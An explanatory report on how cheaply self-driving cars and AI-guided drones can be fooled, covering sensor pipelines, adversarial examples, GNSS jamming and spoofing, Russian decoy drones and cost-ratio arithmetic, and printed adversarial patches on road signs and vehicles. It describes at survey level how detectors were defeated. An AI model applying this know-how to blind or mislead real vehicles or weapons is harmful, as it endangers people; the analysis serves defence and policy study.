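# The cost of fooling autonomous perception: cheap countermeasures against self-driving vehicles and AI-guided weapons

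## How autonomous systems perceive, and the ways to interfere

A perception system is the set of sensors and software a machine uses to find, classify and track what is around it. Self-driving cars, delivery robots, many drones and some of the weapons now flying over Ukraine depend on one. Waymo (2026), an American robotaxi company, reports nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, in more than ten cities. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, a news report on the war in Ukraine, describes a US-made attack drone called the Hornet. An operator reportedly selects an object, sometimes one that software has already flagged, and the drone then flies the attack by itself.

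Self-driving vehicles and AI-guided weapons act on the output of their sensors and models, so anyone can try to stop one without touching it by changing what it senses. Paint, dummies, printed patterns, laser light and false radio signals can all do this. In this report, a countermeasure is anything that makes a perception system miss an object, misread it, or detect one that isn't there.

### From sensor to steering

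When a self-driving car approaches a stopped truck from behind and an armed drone searches the same road from above, both machines process the truck in much the same order. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and countermeasures, describes one layout common to cars, ground robots and drones: perception, localisation (working out where the machine is), prediction, planning and control.

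*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews the main sensors and their limits. A camera records the light that reaches it and is the sensor used to read signs, brake lights and lane markings, but darkness, bad weather and obstructions all degrade its performance. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure distance. A pulse returns from a truck 60 metres ahead in 0.4 millionths of a second, and many such measurements form a three-dimensional "point cloud". LiDAR works in the dark, but it performs worse in heavy rain, fog or snow and returns few points from distant objects. Radar works similarly, using radio waves to measure distance, direction and speed. It has a longer range than LiDAR and works in any weather, but its picture is much coarser.

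A satellite navigation receiver works out its own position from the time signals take to arrive from orbit, and measures nothing about the truck. ESA's *How does it work?* explains that distances to three satellites narrow the position to two points, one of which is usually absurd, and that a fourth satellite corrects the receiver's clock. The clock must be accurate because radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second.

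Manufacturers use different combinations of these sensors. Gupta and Passerone give indicative figures of eight to eleven outside cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla's cars, and 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars for Waymo's newest vehicle. Waymo says the LiDAR and radar compensate when conditions limit the cameras' view.

Detection identifies objects in the measurements. For each object, a camera detector outputs a box $b$ around part of the image, a label such as "truck", and a confidence score $s$. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), another survey of attacks on perception, writes this output as $(b, \text{class}, s)$. Detectors generally discard candidates that score below some threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a truck scores 0.3, the detector discards it, and every later stage that relies on this camera proceeds as if the truck were not there.

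Tracking links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that the system has a single truck with a position and a speed instead of unrelated sightings. A tracker can usually keep following an object through a few frames in which the detector misses it. Fusion combines the different sensors into one estimate, for instance by matching LiDAR distances to camera pixels, and happens before or after detection, depending on the design. The car's software then predicts whether the truck will stay put, plans a path around it and sends commands to the steering and brakes. On the drone, a person authorises the strike (always, a spokesman for the Ukrainian defence-technology initiative Brave1 told RFE/RL), and the drone steers for the object it is tracking. Both systems have little time to recheck these steps. Zhang and colleagues give 400 cycles a second as a typical rate for the control loop that keeps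 a drone stable.

Khan and colleagues point out a weakness in this arrangement, which is that each stage relies on the stage before it being correct. If the detection stage misses a truck, the planning stage may treat the road as clear, and the vehicle can crash. But tracking or a second sensor may correct the mistake, so an attack that succeeds against a model tested alone may have no effect on the vehicle. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched for research that followed an attack all the way to a failure of the vehicle, and narrowed 9,748 papers down to 21.

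The stages are also less separate in the newest cars than this account suggests. Tesla has replaced its hand-written modules with a single trained network, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that Waymo has moved much closer to that approach than its reputation suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data and outputs objects, and another, built with Google's Gemini model, that interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path, which a separate layer checks. Waymo trains the whole chain together, so driving errors also lead to changes in the perception components. The cars still sense, detect and plan, but engineers no longer write all the interfaces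 between those stages. Zhang and colleagues left such "end-to-end" driving out of their survey, so applying its findings to the newest cars requires some caution.

### How a detector learns, and why it can be confident and wrong

A computer learns what a truck looks like from examples, not from a written description. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot) describes how an algorithm uses examples of inputs and outputs to approximate the relationship between them. Google's Inception image classifier, for instance, learned from millions of labelled images.

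The training algorithm runs a labelled picture through the model, compares the output with the label, and computes a "loss", a number that grows with the error. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, to make the loss slightly smaller, and repeats the process with the next pictures. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, distinguishes this training stage from the deployment stage, in which the model processes new, unlabelled images.

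The model learns whatever features happened to separate trucks from everything else in its training pictures. RFE/RL points out that for a Ukrainian system, forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol of the Russian invasion would be obvious cues. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the outlet that a weapon's detector has to stay narrow, so one trained to recognize military buses must not also identify school buses as targets. That is a sound safety rule, but the other side can exploit it, because the detector may also miss a military truck that no longer resembles the training pictures.

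The confidence score gives less protection than its name suggests. Many classifiers compute a raw score $z_i$ for each label and convert the raw scores into confidences like this:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model has three labels, truck, car and tree. With raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, its confidence in "truck" is 67%, and with scores of 10, 5 and 0 it is above 99%. The formula always divides 100% confidence among the known labels, even when the picture shows none of them. Adding a "background" label helps only partly, because the model learned background from examples too. Ordinary training also doesn't penalize large raw scores on kinds of pictures missing from the training set.

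*On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2018) includes slides in which a classifier labelled pictures as various breeds of dog with 67% to 96% confidence, and an adversarial example as guacamole with 99.99% confidence.

Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", prefers to define it as an input that someone has deliberately designed to make a model err. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, use a photograph of a panda that, after a small calculated change, the model classifies as a gibbon with high confidence. The calculation is similar to the one used in training, except that the attack changes the picture to raise the model's error instead of changing the model to lower it.

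Models can also fail on images that nobody has optimised to fool them. Engineers call an input "out of distribution" when it is unlike the examples in the training set. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, used that phrase to RFE/RL about the stripes that Russian crews have begun painting on their trucks. The number of possible colour images 224 pixels on a side, with 256 levels for each of three colours, is more than 360,000 digits long. Nearly all of these images are meaningless static, but the ones that a person would still recognise as a truck far outnumber the images in any possible training set. Goodfellow and Papernot say that defence is difficult in large part because a model has to be right on every possible input but works well on only a tiny share of them.

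### Four kinds of interference

Blinding overwhelms or obscures a sensor so that it returns no useful data. Strong light can blind a camera, and radio noise can blind a satellite-navigation receiver. Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal that it processes as real. For example, laser pulses that imitate a LiDAR's own echoes can make it detect a vehicle on an empty stretch of road.

*Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a safety bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, covers how jamming and spoofing affect aircraft. Jamming blinds the receiver with radio signals so that it can't lock on to the satellites, and crews usually notice at once. Spoofing makes the receiver compute a wrong position or time. EASA rates it the greater risk because it can take longer to notice. Crews get no alert that distinguishes the two, and the side effects overlap.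 These include false "pull up" warnings in cruise, which have led some crews to climb abruptly.

Decoys and adversarial patterns leave the sensor working normally but cause the system to misinterpret what it records. A decoy, such as a dummy missile launcher, is a physical object that imitates something more valuable or more dangerous. A good decoy fools people as well as machines, and armies were building them long before anyone trained a detector. An adversarial pattern is a print, paint scheme or shape computed to make a trained model err, though a person looking at the same scene may see only an oddly decorated truck.

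The stripes on the trucks fall somewhere between ordinary camouflage and adversarial patterns. By Humphreys's explanation, they only have to be unfamiliar to the classifier, so they don't have to be designed by a computer.

Researchers also sort attacks by result. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected, and an appearing attack makes the system detect a false one. Patterns and spoofed signals can do either. Blinding mostly hides objects, and decoys are meant to cause false detections.

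An autonomous machine can also be stopped in several ways that don't involve perception, such as hacking, which means breaking into its computers or networks. NIST treats hacking as a traditional cybersecurity problem, separate from attacks on machine learning. It does classify "poisoning", or tampering with the training data or the model, as an attack on machine learning, but poisoning requires some control over what goes into the model. The four kinds of interference above require only access to the scene in front of the sensor or the airwaves around it.

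Jamming a drone's control link cuts it off from its operator but doesn't affect its ability to perceive the road. A drone that can recognise and follow a target using its onboard computer may keep flying, which makes its perception worth attacking. A net over the road stops a drone whether or not it has identified a truck correctly.

### Owner and opponent

Computer-security researchers call whoever designs the misleading input the attacker and whoever builds and protects the model the defender. These terms are clear enough for robotaxis but confusing in war. When a truck crew on a supply road in Russian-held Ukraine paints its vehicle to fool a Ukrainian drone, the crew is defending itself against an air attack, but in these terms it is the attacker because it is interfering with the drone's perception. Ukraine is the defender in the war as a whole, the attacker on this road, and the defender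 again in the contest over the drone's software.

This ambiguity in vocabulary can reverse a conclusion about which side benefits. Goodfellow and Papernot remark that attackers seem to have the advantage in physical conflict, since building a nuclear bomb is much easier than building a city that could withstand one. They also observe that attacking a machine-learning model has so far been easier than defending it. On the supply road, these two advantages go to opposite sides, because the side under fire is the one attacking the model. That side benefits if models are easy to fool, so the two remarks together don't show that the aggressor has the advantage.

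In this report, the owner is the side that operates the perception system, whether it is attacking or defending in the wider conflict, and the opponent is the side that tries to make that system fail. A Ukrainian drone unit is an owner, and the Russian truck crew is its opponent. Waymo is also an owner, and its opponent might be a vandal with an altered road sign. The roles are specific to each system and can change quickly. If the truck crew mounts a camera-guided gun to shoot down drones, it becomes an owner too. An owner's response to a countermeasure is a reply, or a counter-countermeasure in military writing.

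Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, but he says the classifier's owner has to retrain it on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the crew can change the paint. In 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot suspected that attackers have this kind of advantage in general. They left open whether defence is hopeless in theory or whether some best strategy would give the advantage to the model's builder, as cryptography gives it to the sender of a secret message. In 2025 NIST still knew of no security proofs like those in cryptography for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and it said most protections only appear to work in practice.

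A system without any mathematical guarantee may still be expensive to fool, so the lack of a proof does not settle whether the attacker or the defender pays more. We still need to ask whether fooling such systems is cheaper than making them hard to fool and, if it is, whether it must stay cheaper.

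## What it means for a countermeasure to be cheaper

Reporting on the war in Ukraine usually compares the cost of weapons by dividing one price by another. C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) compares a Patriot air-defence missile, at over $3 million, with a Shahed, the attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, at as little as $35,000. The resulting ratio is about 85 to 1 against Ukraine. It leaves out how often each weapon works, what each side spent on development, and what the drone would have destroyed if nobody had fired at it.

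### Cost per success

Suppose the opponent spends $F$ on developing a countermeasure and uses it $n$ times, at a unit cost of $c$. If each use has a chance $p$ of working against the system as it stands, the opponent needs $1/p$ uses on average for one success, and each success costs

$$C_{\text{opponent}} = \frac{F/n + c}{p}$$

The owner's bill has the same form. The owner spends $G$ on developing a reply and uses it $m$ times at $r$ each, and each use has a chance $q$ of stopping the countermeasure:

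$$C_{\text{owner}} = \frac{G/m + r}{q}$$

The cost ratio is the owner's figure divided by the opponent's:

$$R = \frac{(G/m + r)/q}{(F/n + c)/p}$$

If $R$ is 5, the owner pays five times as much to stop a countermeasure as the opponent pays to make one work. If $R$ is below 1, the opponent pays more.

A countermeasure's cost per success depends on what counts as success. An adversarial pattern may fool a detector in nine trials out of ten but stop the vehicle in only one, because tracking or a second sensor corrects the other errors. The cost per success is then nine times higher for an attacker who wants to stop the vehicle than for a researcher who only needs to fool the detector.

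Shahed drones show how much the cost of a hit depends on the chance of success. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, prices the drone at about $35,000 and says that fewer than one in ten hit their targets, so each hit cost Russia more than $350,000. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* reports that 28% of the strike drones launched that month hit, which works out to about $124,000 a hit at the same drone price. The two institutes may not count hits alike, but on these figures the cost per hit fell by roughly two-thirds. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, urges the US military to choose weapons by a similar measure, "cost-per-effect", and complains that procurement favours accuracy and reliability instead.

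### Unit, total and marginal cost

*Ghosts of the Road* (War on the Rocks, 2025), by two US Navy officers, works through an example in which "cheap" has several meanings. The VAMPIRE, an American counter-drone launcher, costs about $2.85 million and fires $30,000 rockets at Shahed drones, which the officers price at $50,000. The defender has the advantage in unit price, since a rocket costs 0.6 times as much as a drone. But the defender starts far behind in total cost because of the launcher. After ten drones, the launcher and its rockets have cost $315,000 per drone, more than six times the attacker's figure, and the two sides' total costs are equal only at roughly 144 drones. Once the launcher is in place, the marginal cost of stopping each additional drone stays at $30,000.

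The officers assume that every rocket hits and leave out running costs. If half the rockets miss, shooting down each drone takes $60,000 worth of rockets, and the launcher never pays for itself.

A low marginal cost can also hide a large expense elsewhere. *Four Years On*, from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that Ukraine's F-16 fighters have destroyed well over 2,500 Russian attack drones and decoys. Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively* (2026) reports that the pilots use cannon and rockets where they can, to save missiles. Cannon shells are cheap, but every sortie uses up some of an airframe's limited flying hours, at a rate RUSI calls unsustainable.

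Nearly all the cost of an adversarial pattern is in computing and testing it. After that, each copy costs only the printing. Once a researcher has published a design, the next user's $F$ is close to zero, so counting only the printing gives the right cost for a copyist but much too low a cost for the inventor. The owner's software is likewise expensive to write, as War on the Rocks notes, but the owner can then copy it onto any number of machines.

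### What a success is worth

Neither side decides by the ratio alone. An opponent has reason to attack when a success is worth more than it costs, and an owner has reason to reply when the reply costs less than the damage it prevents. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, build this into a model adapted from one that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, posed around 1951 for Cold War weapons. Their attacker makes $y$ independent attempts at a cost of $c$ each. Every attempt has a chance $s$ of breaching the system, and a breach is worth $V$. The attacker chooses $y$ to maximise

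$$V\left[1-(1-s)^y\right] - cy$$

and makes no attempt at all once $s$ falls to $1-e^{-c/V}$ or lower. When attempts are cheap relative to the prize, that threshold is very nearly $c/V$. The attacker therefore quits at about the point where $c/s$, the cost per success, reaches the value of a success.

In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, a breach is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, and the attacker gives up once vulnerability falls to 9.5%. Before that point, lowering vulnerability can increase the number of attacks. The attacker's best plan is about 1.9 attempts at a vulnerability of 75% (the model allows fractions) and about 3.7 at 24%. The owner is still better off at 24%, because the overall chance of a breach falls from 93% to 63%, but an owner who counted only attacks would think the improvement had made things worse.

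A perception system can make mistakes and still not be worth attacking. An error rate low enough to deter vandals from attacking a delivery robot could be far too high for an air-defence radar, because an attacker gains much more by fooling the radar.

The value of what is being defended can also justify using a weapon that costs far more than the one it stops. Firing a $3 million missile at a $35,000 drone is reasonable if the drone is heading for a power station and nothing cheaper is in range. The same missile is wasted on an empty foam decoy, and Russia sends these decoys because Ukrainian crews have trouble telling them from real drones.

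### Russia's decoy drones

Ukraine is the owner here, since its radars and crews find and track the incoming drones, and Russia is the opponent, even though it is the aggressor. Russia's main decoys are the Gerbera, a foam drone, and the Parodiya, a wooden one. Both carry a reflector that gives a radar echo close to a Shahed's. Ukrinform's *AP: Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys* quotes Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, as saying, "For us, it's just a point on the radar." The crews can see the object's speed, direction and altitude but can't identify it in flight, so they jam it or shoot at it. Some decoys carry cameras, so even one without a warhead may do some harm if it gets through.

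Roughly two in five of the drones Russia launches are decoys. Ihnat gave that share in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, and Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) cites an analyst's estimate of 30–40% for May 2026. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*, a Ukrainian analysis from summer 2026, puts the share at 35–40% in large attacks. It also reports that Russia plans to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys during the year, which would bring the share to 45%.

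Prices are less settled. Maurin (2026), who founded a company that develops decoys, puts the decoys below $10,000, Western interceptor missiles at several hundred thousand to several million dollars, and the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, at $2,500 in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*. Frontliner prices a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000, which is consistent with Maurin's figure but changes the cost comparison considerably. The table therefore uses both $10,000 and $2,500 for the decoy. It takes missile prices from C4ISRNET and leaves out the costs of development, radars and crews. It also assumes that every decoy draws fire and, in the defender's favor, that missiles never miss.

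| Reply | Price per shot (US dollars) | Share that hit | Cost per decoy stopped | Cost ratio, $10,000 decoy | Cost ratio, $2,500 decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | 3,000,000 | 100% | 3,000,000 | 300 | 1,200 |
| NASAMS missile (shorter range) | 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 100 | 400 |
| Sting | 2,500 | 100% | 2,500 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Sting | 2,500 | 50% | 5,000 | 0.5 | 2 |

Against the $10,000 decoy, switching from a Patriot to a Sting cuts the ratio of interceptor cost to decoy cost from 300 to a quarter. Shooting at a decoy by mistake now costs Ukraine far less, even though the decoy and the radar picture are the same and Ukraine has not learned to recognise decoys.

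An interceptor that hits half the time doubles the cost of each kill. At that rate, Ukraine still spends less than Russia against a $10,000 decoy, but twice as much against a $2,500 Gerbera. The Sting would have to hit 83% of the time to break even against a $3,000 Gerbera. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* reports a success rate above 60% for interceptor drones, and United24 Media's *Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills* quotes President Zelenskyy's figure of 68%. The Sting's maker reports 80–90%, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine's 5th Assault Brigade Trades $2,000 Sting Drones For $50,000 Russian Shaheds* (2026). The council, Zelenskyy and the manufacturer all have an interest in reporting high rates, so Ukraine is probably paying somewhat more than Russia against the cheapest decoys.

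Russia, however, sends decoys along with Shaheds. If a Shahed costs $50,000, Frontliner's lower price, and two in five drones are $2,500 decoys, the average drone in the attack costs Russia $31,000, while Ukraine's cost of shooting one down stays the same. The decoys therefore raise the ratio of Ukraine's cost to Russia's by about 60%, whatever Ukraine fires. With Stings that hit half the time, the ratio for the whole attack rises from 0.10 to 0.16, so Ukraine still spends about a sixth of what Russia spends. The ratio of 2 for a decoy alone is relevant to Russia's decision to add one more, but 0.16 is a better guide to whether Ukraine can afford to keep intercepting, though it leaves out the damage done by the drones that get through.

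A missile's price also understates its value if Ukraine can't replace it. Frontliner reports that Lockheed Martin can build at most 52 of the Patriot's PAC-3 interceptors a month, while Russia fires more than 100 ballistic missiles a month at Ukraine. Firing a PAC-3 at a decoy may leave Ukraine without one for a ballistic missile.

The Sting's advantage depended on slow targets. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how interceptor drones gave Ukraine the upper hand in the spring of 2026, and how Russia then launched around 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Breaking Defense that these are too fast for the existing interceptors. In the latest weekly figures, from *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026), Ukraine shot down 77% of the jet-powered drones and stopped 91% of the others, using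 all its defences. A jet engine raises the cost ratio without deceiving anyone, because it lowers the interceptor's chance of a hit and pushes Ukraine back towards more expensive weapons. It may also make the decoys less effective, since the radar shows speed and a slow foam drone should give a fast one little cover.

The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, argues that in an industrial war the attacker can almost always send more than the defender can afford to stop. That looks right for ballistic missiles in 2026, but the arithmetic above doesn't support it for slow drones.

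### The test at the margin

American planners had faced the same problem with nuclear missiles. In a speech in February 1985, Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, said the United States should deploy a missile defence only if it could survive an attack on itself and was "cost-effective at the margin". He meant that adding more defence should be cheap enough to leave the Soviet Union no incentive to overcome it by adding missiles, or decoys released alongside the warheads.

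At the margin, money already spent on development drops out of both formulas. Nitze's condition then becomes

$$\frac{r}{q} < \frac{c}{p}$$

For a defense to be cheaper, stopping one more threat must cost less than making one more threat work. The Sting interceptor meets this test against a $10,000 decoy even if it hits only half the time, but fails it against a $2,500 decoy. The Patriot fails against both.

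Nitze looked at the cost of the next unit because an arms race has no natural end. If each addition costs the opponent less than it costs the owner, the opponent can keep adding until the owner runs out of money. How soon that happens depends on the two budgets. An owner with ten times the opponent's budget can sustain a cost ratio of 5, at least for a while. War on the Rocks rejects this kind of reasoning because every dollar spent is unavailable for other purposes. That is a good reason to look for a cheaper reply, but a rich owner may still prefer overpaying to being hit.

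Political scientists use a similar ratio for whole wars. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann define the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. A high value therefore favours the defender, whereas a high cost ratio as defined above favours whoever is fooling the perception system. Glaser and Kaufmann also assume that both sides use their forces about as well as they can. This matters in Ukraine, where firing a Patriot at a foam decoy is a poor choice, usually made for lack of a better one. The resulting ratio of 300 reflects a shortage of cheap interceptors more than any permanent advantage of decoys.

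The two ratios can also point in opposite directions, since the side that fools the machines may be bombing cities or, like the truck crew on the supply road, under attack. Kallenborn suggests in *Swords and Shields* that unreliable autonomous weapons may favour defence overall, because a defending army has more control over the surroundings where the weapons must work. That seems plausible for ground that an army has prepared to defend, but it has little bearing on an air raid.

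In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that the balance between offense and defense can shift as both sides invest more, even if technology doesn't change. In their models of ground invasion and of attacks on software, growing investment helps the attacker at first, then the defender once investment is high enough. A small invading force can find gaps in a long front with few defenders, but not once there are enough troops to cover the whole front. With software, both sides search for the same flaws, and a defender who searches hard enough will already have fixed most of the ones the attacker finds.

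The same could happen with decoys. Suppose Ukraine could pay $50 million (an invented figure) for software that reliably identifies Gerberas and costs nothing to run. That would be $50,000 per decoy if it were used against 1,000 of them, far more than a Gerbera costs, but only $1,000 per decoy against the 50,000 that Russia reportedly plans for 2026. Ukraine would then have the advantage, provided Russia didn't alter the decoy first. The cost ratio therefore depends partly on scale, and the result of a small trial may not hold in a large war. It is less clear whether trained models improve with investment as Garfinkel and Dafoe's software does. Their argument assumes a stock of flaws that a defender can work through, but the number of images that might fool a model is enormous.

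### Roadside bombs

The American campaign against roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan is a hard case for these definitions because ample funding did not close the gap. War on the Rocks describes billions of dollars spent on jammers, sensors and heavy vehicles with V-shaped hulls that deflect a blast. The insurgents changed tactics seemingly overnight, while most American changes took months of contracting and production. The article puts the cost ratio at 1000 to 1 and concludes that the protection saved lives but never reversed the imbalance.

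It gives no calculation for that number, which could mean several things. Dividing the price of an armoured vehicle by the price of a bomb would give a number of about that size, but a vehicle protects its crew on every patrol and may outlast several bombs. Dividing the whole programme's budget by the number of bombs it stopped would be closer to the owner's formula. The insurgents spent more than the price of one bomb per death, because many bombs killed nobody.

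Even so, armour had little chance of closing a gap that wide. If better vehicles made a bomb ten times less likely to kill, each death would cost the insurgents ten times as much, but a ratio of 1000 would fall only to 100, and that leaves out the price of the vehicles. Killing was also only part of the aim. According to the article, the insurgents needed only to make convoys feel hunted. A bomb, or a heap of rubbish that might contain one, does that by slowing a convoy down, and armour doesn't prevent the delay.

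The campaign failed Nitze's test but was probably still worth much of its cost, because it protected soldiers' lives. The most expensive response was not the best one, however. War on the Rocks suggests that training troops to recognise the signs of a bomb and limit their exposure may have done the most to reduce casualties.

The insurgents' speed also kept the ratio high. Each new jammer or armour kit had its own development cost, and a change of tactics shortened its useful life, so the United States had to spread that cost over fewer uses. Any estimate of what a countermeasure or its reply costs should therefore account for how long it stays useful. Software has an advantage over armour here, because an owner can update a whole fleet without building anything. But War on the Rocks also notes that Russia has repainted warships and laid tyres on bombers to confuse image-recognition software,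 and that it is unknown how much the updates needed to restore such software cost or how long they take.

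## Printed, painted and shaped patterns that mislead trained models

A tyre on a bomber's wing and a computer-designed pattern can both make a detector fail, but for different reasons, and the tyre takes far less preparation.

Tyres put the aircraft outside the detector's training distribution, where its output is unreliable and hard to predict, even for the crew that laid them out. The crew needs no access to the model and no particular design. An adversarial pattern instead exploits features the model has learned. Its designer uses a copy of the model, or a similar one, to search for an image that pushes the output towards a mistake. Such a pattern can be more reliable than a random oddity, but only against models that respond to the same features.

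Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book about AI and military power, describes a test of the simpler method. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a sensor to detect people approaching a squad in a city. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the sensor for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot carrying it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider, so a human guard would almost certainly have noticed a moving box.

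The detector had learned to recognize walking Marines and little else. The Marines also knew more about it than most opponents would, because their own squad had supplied the training data and they could guess what it left out. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test doesn't indicate what AI could do even in 2023, and a detector trained on more varied pictures might well catch a somersaulting man.

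A computed pattern also has to work through a camera. A researcher who edits a digital image controls every pixel the model receives, but ink, sunlight, air and the lens all alter a printed pattern, and its designer doesn't choose the camera's distance or angle. At four times the distance, the print covers a sixteenth as many pixels, and fine detail blurs into flat colour. An oblique view squashes the pattern, and glare or shade changes its colours. The designer therefore has to settle for a pattern that works fairly well across many views instead of perfectly in one.

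Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this compromise by testing simulated decals on vehicles seen from above against a model that labels every pixel of an image. Printable decals computed separately for each of 24 images all worked, but a single decal meant for every vehicle, height and position worked on 42% of the same images. Only the single decal could be used in a real attack, because an attacker can't reprint a decal for each frame of a video.

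### Stickers on road signs

*Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 78 attack methods, treats a printed sticker from 2017 as a milestone. Tom Brown and colleagues placed the sticker next to a banana, and an image classifier labelled the banana a toaster with high confidence. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made sign classifiers misread road signs by sticking black and white blocks on them. Song and colleagues extended the method the same year to a detector, which has to find a sign in the picture as well as name it, and succeeded about 85% of the time indoors and 64–73% outdoors.

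Policy writers soon took up these results. A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center warned that a few pieces of tape could turn a stop sign into a green light for a self-driving car. This warning went beyond the evidence, because the sign experiments had fooled only models, and a car has other sources of information.

Later researchers tried to make the stickers less noticeable, for instance by imitating graffiti or using shadows. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) argues that adjusting a patch's content, shape, size and position for the greatest effect inevitably makes it conspicuous. A conspicuous sticker may still fool a car once, but a road crew can spot and remove it, so each use costs its designer more.

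The 2018 method still works on some undefended models. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested it on a real speed-limit sign with four classifiers, using stickers designed to fool other models. The classifiers misread the sign in 10 of 16 cases, and in 4 of 16 with the paper's own defence added. The sample is small, and the camera was never more than 4.6 metres away. A car travelling at 35 miles an hour covers that distance in 0.3 seconds, so it would have to read the sign from much farther away, where the stickers look smaller.

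### What a pattern costs

Researchers rarely price these attacks in money. Wei and colleagues offer the nearest thing to a common scale, scoring each attack from 0 to 1 on effectiveness ($E$), robustness to changed conditions ($R$), stealth ($S$), aesthetics ($A$), practicability ($P$) and economics ($C$). They combine the scores like this:

$$\text{score} = 0.3E + 0.2R + 0.2S + 0.1A + 0.1P + 0.1C$$

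Most printed stickers and posters score 0.99 on economics, so they differ little in cost. At the other extreme, clothing that hides its wearer from infrared cameras scores 0. The score is based on the cost of making the object, which the survey estimates from experience where a study gave no figure. It therefore reflects little of the computing and testing that account for most of an inventor's costs.

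Adding a score for cost to a score for success is also an odd way to compare attacks. An attack that never worked could still score 0.7 overall if it did perfectly on everything else, though its cost per success would be infinite. The survey gives one printed attack a perfect score for effectiveness and 0.99 for economics, but only 0.17 for robustness. Each copy is cheap, but the cost per success could still be high once the light or the viewing angle changes. Wei and colleagues found no steady improvement over the years in overall scores for attacks on general image classifiers.

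### Patterns seen from the air

Drones mostly see vehicles from above, and a pattern meant to fool them has to work over a wide range of distances. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report for the US military, considered an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from American surveillance. They first tested a purely digital attack on a small image classifier. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one who knew neither the training data nor the design still cut it to 18%. Keeping those details secret therefore protected this model very little, even though the report emphasizes how much an attacker must know. The researchers suggest that the simple dataset may have made the attacker's stand-in model unusually similar to the real one.

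The patterns did much worse in print than on screen, where they had reduced detection rates to nearly zero. The team drove a Jeep around a desert property in California, with and without patterns, while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet. At about 100 feet, the patterns could still disrupt the detectors, and the software marked the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly and the effect disappeared.

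*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the team's technical paper on the experiment, calls the printed attacks "entirely ineffective". The report's more qualified account matters for attack drones because they must come below 100 feet to hit a vehicle, though they may already be tracking it by then. The technical paper also acknowledges that some of the evaluation was qualitative and that none of the detectors was optimised for the site. One detector often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a pattern.

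The experiment also gives some idea of what it costs to invent such a pattern. The prints were a small part of the work, which also required a vehicle, a remote site, a professional drone photographer and 22 video sequences.

RAND's researchers concluded that a pattern might have to be as large as a football field to be useful, which would limit it to objects that rarely move. They were considering surveillance by an aircraft at perhaps 25,000 feet. A pattern meant to fool a small drone at 100 feet could be much smaller.

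*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports more success with printed patterns on real cars. When the cars were filmed from about 40 metres up (130 feet), the best layout cut an aerial detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Results from a drone at about 60 metres were less consistent, with figures as far apart as 21% and 75%. The best layout in digital tests was not the best outdoors.

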